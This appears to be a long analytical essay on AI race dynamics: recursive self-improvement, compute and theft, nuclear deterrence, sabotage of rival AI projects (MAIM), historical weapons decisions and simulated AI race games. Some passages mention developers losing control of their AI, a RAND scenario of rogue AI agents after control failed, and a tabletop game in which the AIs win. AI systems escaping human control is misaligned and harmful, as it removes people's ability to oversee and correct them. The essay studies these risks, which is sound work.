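*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers a hypothetical developer that builds an AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold, the copies would do a decade's worth of development in a year. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion", and they think the first state to achieve one might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely.

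With a tenfold speed-up, a developer four months ahead would make 40 months of ordinary progress before its rival's speed-up began. If the rival then sped up by the same amount, it would make that progress in four months. The leader's advantage in capability would have grown tenfold, but it would still be only four months ahead. This would put the follower in more danger without giving the leader more time for testing. The leader would gain time only if it used its temporary superiority to hold the rival back, or if the rival could not get the same speed-up, perhaps because it had too few chips.

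In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power if AI progress began to sustain its own acceleration. They doubt that this has begun.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. This might not happen even if AI did all of the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

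Their test multiplies three quantities:

- **The return to research.** This is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes with each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. The estimate is about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** The estimate is about 6.5, if capability is the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
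- **The effect of capability on research effort.** Nobody has measured this well.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the third quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by about 15 per cent.

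Cunningham and his co-authors roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, and passing the test would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and his co-authors think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

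But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect is probably growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The developers' own measurements, which Cunningham and colleagues collect, mostly point upward:

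- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50 per cent.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

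None of these figures shows how much sooner the next model will arrive. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and OpenAI's figure measures its spending on AI coding, not the benefit. But a company probably wouldn't increase its spending a hundredfold on something its researchers found useless.

Other evidence suggests that AI-driven AI research will run into bottlenecks. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments rather than final training runs. Thousands of AI systems doing research would have to share the same chips. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs, so better algorithms cannot fully replace more hardware. In developers' safety reports, models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but failed at most of the complex debugging problems. If AI speeds up only some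 parts of research, progress may speed up briefly and then slow down when the other parts hold it back.

Acceleration could also be limited to work that a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. A country might then be years ahead in software but only slightly ahead in building drones. It could have powerful cyberweapons without anything close to a decisive strategic advantage.

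Outsiders may find it hard to tell when the self-improvement loop becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If the feedback is stronger, each improvement leads to larger ones. This can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid without it. A government that sees its rival improving quickly therefore can't tell whether the rival's small lead is about to become a large one, and may assume that it is.

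### Copying and theft

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, explains why a lead of this size may not be decisive. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to expect that reaching a certain level will let a developer dominate everyone one level below. Perhaps no level gives that much advantage, and a developer at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

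Followers also have advantages. If each advance takes more resources than the last, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A follower can train its model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. It can also steal the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand the best-funded operations of the most capable states. They put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 and doubt that any quick fix would get them to level 4 or 5 within months.

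Theft would be especially damaging during recursive self-improvement, because the thief would get the automated researcher as well as everything it had discovered. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by the research group Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take most of it overnight. But the thief would still need chips to run the stolen system, and a country with a ninth of the computing power could run only about a ninth as many copies.

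In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the defense analyst Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expected to copy it and put it to better use. An American developer that rushed its launch to stay ahead of such a follower would take a large risk for a short-lived advantage.

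Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that recursive self-improvement fast enough to keep one developer ahead of all its competitors would also leave less time to keep the AI under control. A developer that lost control of its AI would have no advantage to use.

### How much verification a lead can buy

*Against racing to AGI* argues that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop when the results are bad. To stop without losing its lead, the developer needs enough time for repairs as well as testing. Suppose that testing a system takes three months, fixing a serious fault takes six, and testing the repaired system takes another three, for a total of twelve. A developer with a four-month lead would have time to find the fault but not to fix it. It would then have to choose between losing its lead and launching a system it knew to be dangerous.

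Racing also leaves less time for safety research in general. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a race doubles the speed of development, so researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it in their own work, before a more powerful one replaces it.

However, a leader that pauses may lose less than a month of its lead for each month of the pause. *America First*, an article on coordinated pacing, suggests that slowing American developers would probably also slow open models elsewhere. Suppose that a follower normally makes a fraction *f* of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader keeps its new system unreleased and safe from theft, the follower closes the gap at 1 − *f* of its usual speed. A lead of *T* months then lasts *T*/(1 − *f*) months, so a four-month lead lasts eight months if *f* is one half and twelve if *f* is two-thirds. Good security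 could therefore add months of testing time, though the leader would have to give up the income from selling its best model.

Preventing copying slows only the rivals that depend on it. An American company also competes with other American companies, which may be only weeks behind and doing original research. A national lead over China does not give any one of these companies time for verification unless the others also agree to wait.

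### Nine times the computing power

Parrack thinks America's lead of a few months in research matters much less than its lead in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one. Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 per cent of total capacity in its comparison and China 12 per cent, or about six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one and rising.

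Parrack asks whether the United States could "pace the frontier" without too much risk to its national security. He means running AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI, and he assumes this would be good for safety. He also notes that mishaps, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time.

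Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, since research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. By the same rule, an American project with a research budget capped at twice China's would work about 1.4 times as fast. If nobody copied or stole its results, its lead would grow by about five months a year, so a four-month lead would reach twelve months after about 19 months.

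Chips not used for research could run AI workers. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment, 17 times China's 0.5. Parrack suggests that this would let the United States field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

One of the three objections he considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If a leading American lab has 3.5 times the computing power of each Chinese lab, four Chinese labs that merged would have more than the American lab. The United States as a whole would still have far more, but only a government or an agreement between companies could pool it.

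Export controls might also fail. Anthropic, which supports tighter controls, describes a 2028 scenario in which Chinese firms have caught up because the United States left loopholes open. But building an independent chip industry is slow. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that Chinese chipmakers will still be behind in 2027 and 2028, the years it identifies as crucial for an intelligence explosion. Smuggled or imported chips could narrow the gap much sooner.

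Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident, which is the most serious objection if the feedback loop is strong. By the square-root rule, nine times the computing power makes research only three times as fast, so if China were the first to get a tenfold speed-up from automated researchers, it would pull ahead until the United States had automated its own research too. To avoid this, the United States would have to know quite accurately how close both countries were to automating research. If the loop is weak, both this objection and the case for racing are much weaker.

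Parrack's argument suggests that American fears of losing a few months are exaggerated. It is not reassuring for China, which has a ninth of America's computing power and so may doubt that it could ever win by competing patiently.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Even a country with a huge lead would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI could track submarines and mobile missile launchers, confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions, or make missile defense good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. They also think a superintelligence would speed up all later military inventions, including some nobody has thought of.

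The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any of this would be enough. A country that wants to escape nuclear retaliation must either destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defense. Either would require thousands of sensors, missiles, machines and people to work together on the first try, without a realistic test beforehand. Fearon does not see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

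The weaker country can also respond. Fearon suggests:

- adding decoys, and moving forces unpredictably
- disconnecting command systems from outside networks
- moving missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, if the oceans become transparent
- hiding weapons on the seabed, or smuggling them into the enemy's territory, if missile defenses become too good

Russia has already been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

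Economic superiority would not guarantee a decisive advantage either. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake.

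Fearon also doubts that discoveries would turn into power quickly. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the factories, train the troops and make thousands of decisions that people disagree about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite similar work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Mueller expects major economies and armed forces to take more than a few years after the arrival of AGI to integrate it widely.

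Fearon's argument strongly suggests that a four-month lead would not be decisive. A country can hardly redesign its armed forces in four months, and its rival would be building similar AI before the new weapons were ready. The argument is less convincing for a lead of several years, because the rival's countermeasures also require decisions and factories. A leader with automated industry might build its anti-submarine sensors before a slower rival had moved its submarines. Fearon's claim is also about countries with well-protected nuclear forces, and some countries have few nuclear weapons or none.

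Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals. But he thinks useful discussion of policy becomes impossible if people may imagine any power that physics allows. Racing to acquire such powers would also make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

An advantage could be valuable without being decisive. Fearon accepts that better targeting and cyberattacks might help a country seize or defend disputed territory, for example in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A government might run considerable risks for such an advantage, but it could not justify them by saying that losing the race would mean losing everything.

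### Attacking a rival's project

Launching an unverified AI only loosely resembles a nuclear first strike. Katzke and Futerman fear that a country might attack a rival's AI project, which would be an actual first strike. Mueller considers this kind of preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race, and notes that the targets could include power plants and researchers as well as data centers.

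History gives some reason to take this seriously. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

An attack on a data center is much easier to contemplate than a nuclear attack on a country, because it need not kill many people and may be deniable. In an invented example, a country would lose 100 if its rival succeeded. It would lose 2 by attempting covert sabotage, which works one time in ten, and 30 by launching a missile strike, which works nine times in ten. Most of the 30 comes from the risk of war. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the rival has more than a 20 per cent chance of success, and a missile strike if it has more than a 33 per cent chance. If sabotage works half the time, its threshold falls to 4 per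 cent. Mueller similarly argues that defenses deter an attack only if the attacker would lose a lot by trying, since a country with little to lose from an attempt may make one even when it will probably fail.

Both sides may have a motive to attack. The laggard wants to prevent the leader from winning, and Mueller notes that a country that already has AGI might attack to stop others from catching up. A defender can harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer reassurance. Threats of retaliation work poorly if nobody can tell whether sabotage or an ordinary bug caused a training run to fail.

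### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attacks on AI projects could keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state bids for superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project, because they would be in danger whether the state kept control of its AI or lost it. States expect this, so none makes the attempt. They think MAIM already describes the world, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable.

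The attacks form a ladder that starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes and wider hostilities. For the threat to work, several conditions must hold:

- **Visibility.** Rivals must notice a dangerous project in time and be able to tell it from ordinary commercial AI.
- **Vulnerability.** Rivals must be able to damage the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that data centers above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Underground ones would take three to five times as long to build, and spies and hackers could still get in.
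- **Credibility.** Each government must believe that the others are willing to attack, and all must know roughly what would provoke them.

One proposal is to build data centers far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and let inspectors in. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the conditions would last. As algorithms and chips improve, a dangerous project needs a smaller facility. Cunningham and colleagues use a common estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years. The estimate could be too high, since efficiency gains may be smaller outside the largest training runs, but dangerous projects will probably still become harder to spot by satellite.

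Defenses could improve as well. A leading project might use its own AI to fix security flaws until missiles were the only threat left. A government might then bomb a data center that it mistakenly thought housed a secret project. The two philosophers also note that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not expect anyone to bomb a data center over it. The philosophers remain undecided about MAIM, since a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and deterrence might at least buy time.

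The effect on verification depends on how reliable the sabotage is. If rivals could always stop a project, nobody would have a reason to start one, and the temptation to launch early would disappear. But suppose a project faces a 10 per cent chance of being disabled in each month before launch. It then has a 73 per cent chance of surviving three months of testing, but only a 28 per cent chance of surviving twelve. A government that went ahead anyway would want to finish quickly and in secret. Moderately effective sabotage could therefore deter some projects and make the remaining ones more reckless.

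Inspection could change this incentive. If rivals agreed to leave a project alone while inspectors confirmed that it was only testing its system, lengthy testing would no longer expose it to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept such inspections. But the rivals would need to trust the inspectors a great deal, because within hours of a successful test the project could go ahead with the launch they were trying to prevent.

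### Belief in a decisive advantage

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence and stability than the true rate of progress. The same holds for the decision to launch, so Fearon's argument can restrain only governments that believe it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says many American policymakers and think tanks believe the first country to reach something like AGI will win the competition.

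The launch-threshold formula shows how much such a belief could matter. Suppose that in the bitter race, with the same risks and the same even chance that the rival launches first, a government values a rival's safe victory at 0.2 if it would be decisive and at 0.8 if not.

| Government's estimate of the chance that victory is decisive | Launch threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 26.6% |
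| 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 45.5% |

A government that is certain of a decisive advantage accepts almost twice as much risk as one that dismisses the idea. Convincing it that the advantage is unlikely would considerably reduce the risk it accepts, and would not require a treaty. But even a government that dismisses the idea accepts a high risk, because its rival is reckless and it still prefers to win.

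*Against racing to AGI* tries to show that doubts about decisive advantage change the best strategy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first give each state a payoff of 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They then reduce the payoff from racing alone to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

With these payoffs, however, a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains by racing if its rival races. Any doubt that the rival will hold back therefore makes racing the better choice. The conclusion depends on the paper's further claim that cooperation brings benefits of its own. If those benefits raised the payoff from mutual restraint to 4, a state should hold back whenever it thought its rival more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

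In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a race to AGI had not begun. They noted that governments were investing relatively little, talent still moved between leading labs and countries, and many advanced models were open-weight. If they were right, a country that started racing could cause the race it feared.

States may go years without knowing what their rivals can do. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period of this uncertainty before AGI, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's proposal depends heavily on transparency, because a fast race in secret would leave governments just as uncertain about one another, with less time to test their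 own systems.

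## Past weapons programmes and simulated AI races

Between 1942 and 1969, American officials decided at least four times whether to go ahead with a weapon that might endanger people beyond its targets. They went ahead three times, but only the hydrogen bomb decision clearly depended on what a rival might do. Simulation games and experiments resemble the AI race more closely, though their players have little at stake.

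### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer brought a small group of physicists to Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might be hot enough to fuse light atoms in the air or the sea. The heat from that fusion could make neighboring atoms fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe doubted this almost immediately, but Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, who was running the research.

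Teller studied the problem further with Emil Konopinski, and they reported their results with a third physicist, C. Marvin. A reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. They most feared reactions between nitrogen nuclei, though they also considered the hydrogen in steam rising from the ocean. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger.

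The losses still exceeded the gains, because hot electrons quickly radiate their energy away and the air lets the radiation escape. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

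On the last page, the three physicists were less certain. They could not entirely rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

They wrote this in 1946, after three atomic bombs had exploded. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) instead dates the report to about six months before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. If the 1946 date is right, the people who approved the test must have relied on physicists' earlier calculations and those physicists' confidence in them. Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible" and had settled the question.

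The best-known figure for the risk of destroying the Earth is doubtful. The novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the risk had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. But the physicists were comparing energy gains with energy losses, which doesn't yield a probability, and Bethe later rejected the story. If Compton did set that limit, it was strict. With some 2.3 billion people alive, it allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. A 3 per cent risk from an AI launch would be 10,000 times that limit.

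In 1942 the Americans feared that Germany was ahead of them, so they had a strong reason to hurry. But a few theorists could check Teller's idea on paper, while the rest of the project needed three years to produce enough uranium and plutonium, so nobody had to choose between finishing the check and winning the race. Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test. The real history therefore lacks the dilemma in Castle Bravissimo, and we can't infer from it whether the same people would have accepted a 1 per cent risk to beat Hitler.

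### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project because he wanted to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's military director, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. In *Rotblat Account*, he says he felt betrayed. He had also begun to think that the Germans were unlikely to finish first, since the Americans were taking so long.

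Rotblat stayed on the Allied bomb project for some months because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut to a bomb, as *Joseph Rotblat* explains. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German scientists were nowhere near a bomb. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist to leave the Allied project on moral grounds.

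Rotblat gives several reasons why colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany carried on:

- Most often, they were curious and wanted to see whether their predictions would come true.
- Some thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan.
- Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

He adds that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. None of the reasons he gives for their staying involves losing a race. Those reasons are plausible, though he was the only one who left and he wrote his account four decades later. Security officers had forbidden him to discuss his own reasons before he went, so he pieced together his colleagues' reasons for staying from earlier and later conversations.

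The people who could have stopped the Manhattan Project did not want to. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Groves expected the Soviet Union to need perhaps 20 years to build a bomb. A group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned in June 1945 that other countries would catch up within a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race harder to prevent. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Compton advised the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Bostrom cites the historian David Holloway's judgment that, without its spies, it would have needed only another year or two.

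In 1945, the bomb's immediate danger was to the enemy. A nuclear arms race threatened everyone, and Niels Bohr had told Rotblat he feared one, but that danger was distant and easy to set aside. The officials accepted it while they believed they were far ahead. In the launch-threshold model, a developer with no rival waits whenever that would make its system safer. The Manhattan Project doesn't test that prediction directly, because the bomb worked as its makers intended and delay would not have made it safer. But the project shows that fear of a rival can start work that then continues for other reasons. An AI company founded to get ahead of a careless competitor might likewise carry on at full speed after the competitor had failed.

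### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test in August 1949 surprised most American officials. Teller, the physicist Ernest Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an urgent effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use a fission explosion to set off fusion. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice.

The committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. It judged that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Only the difficulty of delivering such a bomb seemed to limit its power. All eight members present still opposed a crash program, and suggested that the United States could better strengthen itself by building more fission bombs and improving them.

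They disagreed about what to say to the Soviet Union. Six members wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the weapon. They called it a possible instrument of genocide and worried about the worldwide effects of the radioactivity from even a few very large explosions. They argued that American fission bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviets built one anyway. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to make American restraint conditional by inviting other countries to join a pledge. They thought a violation would probably come to light even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb and other countries could detect the test.

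The commission's members voted three to two against the program, but the military chiefs considered a Soviet monopoly on the weapon intolerable. President Truman then appointed a committee made up of the secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman. At a meeting of about seven minutes on January 31, 1950, he asked them whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead.

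When Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, he had little information about Soviet progress, and American scientists had no workable design. The one Teller favored proved unworkable. They found a better design in 1951, and the United States exploded a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. Soviet scientists had begun studying the problem in the 1940s, before Truman's decision. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb, partly powered by fusion, in August 1953 and a modern two-stage bomb in November 1955.

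Two people who worked on the hydrogen bomb later came to different conclusions about American restraint. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up without serious danger, because it already had a large stock of fission bombs. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on. Both could be right, since the United States might have been able to wait safely even if waiting would not have changed Soviet behavior.

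In the hydrogen bomb case, rivalry led a government to accept a danger that its own advisers thought extended to all of humanity. Truman's question about the Russians resembles the reasoning of a player in a race model who expects the other to go ahead regardless. But unlike the risk of launching an unverified AI, the danger lay mainly in a future war, which Truman could hope to prevent by deterrence. He had no reason to think that building the bomb would itself kill the Americans he wanted to protect.

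The government never offered the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, so their proposal was never tried. It relied on weapons tests being visible from abroad, and a developer that deploys an AI inside its own laboratory may give no comparable signal.

### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defense. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The military had finished destroying these weapons by 1973.

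The decision followed a government-wide review, during which outside scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, also argued for renunciation. Biological weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, so commanders could not count on them in battle. They were also fairly cheap, so if they became common, poorer countries could use them to threaten the United States. The United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from adding biological ones. Nixon also cited the danger to everyone, saying that such weapons might cause global epidemics and have uncontrollable consequences.

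American intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program but knew little about it. Nixon did not make his decision depend on whether the program existed. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union then greatly expanded its secret program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

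Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were lying about having ended theirs. By his account, the Soviets prepared large quantities of smallpox, a contagious disease that could have spread far beyond any target. If he is right, suspicion of a rival helped lead the Soviets to accept a danger to the whole world, even though the Americans had in fact stopped.

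The American decision is a real example of a great power giving up a weapon without waiting for its competitor. It didn't persuade the Soviet Union to do the same, but there is no sign that the United States lost any important military advantage. Nuclear weapons could still deter a biological attack, and few American planners thought that biological weapons would win a war. A government that believed superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage would expect it to win a conflict and would doubt that existing weapons could deter a rival that had it. The case therefore gives reason to hope for restraint over lesser AI capabilities, such as a particular cyberweapon, but much less reason to hope for restraint in the final stage of a race.

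The precedent also shows how verification affects a rival's fears. The Soviets cheated without American officials being able to see it, and would not believe that the Americans were complying.

### The trouble with learning from survivors

All four decisions were American, and historians know a great deal about them because the US government later opened many of its records. Soviet leaders faced similar choices, often with poorer information and more fear, but fewer of their records are public. A different set of four cases might show more recklessness or more restraint.

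Survivors will always find a perfect record of gambles with the whole world, because if the atmosphere had burned in 1945, nobody would be around to count it as a failure. Even without this problem, a short run of successes proves little. Ten independent gambles, each with a 25 per cent risk of disaster, would all turn out well about 6 per cent of the time, and the survivors might easily conclude that the risks had been small.

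History is more useful as evidence about how people make decisions. We could learn something about decision-makers from Truman's seven-minute meeting and Rotblat's solitary departure no matter how the Cold War had ended.

### Role-playing the race

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies trying to develop very powerful AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

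The tabletop version has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. In each turn, a team does two things:

- It chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, such as proposing a treaty or spying on a rival.
- It divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which shows what AI research a team must complete before it can move on to later discoveries and applications.

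Each team commits to its choices without knowing the others', and the facilitator then works out all the results together. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

These rules put cautious teams at a disadvantage. A team that uses one of its two actions to negotiate a safety agreement has only one left for everything else that turn. It must also choose its speed before it can see whether the others have slowed down, much like the players in the two-developer game.

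Gruetzemacher and his co-authors report that races were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Stolen technology and sudden crises changed the course of games, and companies' interests clashed with those of their governments. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says the results validate the fear that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

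"Validating" is too strong a word, because the game begins with conditions resembling a race and so can't show how likely a race is. One of its two stated purposes is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and the people who developed it also ran it and reported the lessons. Those lessons come from a structured interview with three senior facilitators about what they had seen. An expert in such interviews led it, which helps, but the facilitators may still have remembered disasters better than dull successes. The games are better evidence of how an agreement can fail than of how often agreements fail.

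The players also have nothing real at stake. This could make them bolder than real officials, who would have to live with a catastrophe. But it could equally make them more cautious, because they give up no real power, money or national security when they agree to slow down.

### Exercises for officials

In RAND's exercises, the players act as senior American officials meeting to advise the president. Rich Girven reports that his team ran 52 sessions over about a year, using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players per session.

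*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

Players often recommended more investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data for the American laboratories. Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Others put safety first and were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding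 with China.

This is some of the more direct evidence that believing in a decisive first move can weaken precautions. A government's usual procedures are a form of checking, and the players who expected the largest prize were the most willing to skip them. However, Predd and colleagues report what people said in six discussions, and the players may have held their opinions beforehand. An official who is hawkish about China might both believe in first-mover advantage and favor aggressive measures, without either view causing the other. The players also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether any such advantage would last, so at least some of them weren't sure it would.

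*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four runs of another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which officials respond to rogue AI agents. The scenario begins after control has failed, so it adds little about why someone might risk such a failure.

The AI Futures Project runs longer exercises, which can take more than six hours. One player reported opposite outcomes in two games, depending on which government wanted to stop. In the first, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the worried and competent government, and it was unwilling to accept either extinction or American dominance. The American side and the AI companies behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

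The player attributed the difference to China having much less leverage. That fits Parrack's estimate of the American lead in computing power, since the side with most of the chips can slow the whole race by slowing itself. But two games are weak evidence, and their results can depend on what the referee already believes about AI, because the referee has to decide on the spot whether an unexpected move succeeds.

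### A race for money

Laboratory experiments can at least penalize participants for mistakes. In contests where the highest scorer wins a prize, participants often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tests whether something similar happens in a simple AI race, using the choices of 338 people recruited online.

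The participants played in pairs. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Races averaged between nine and ten rounds.

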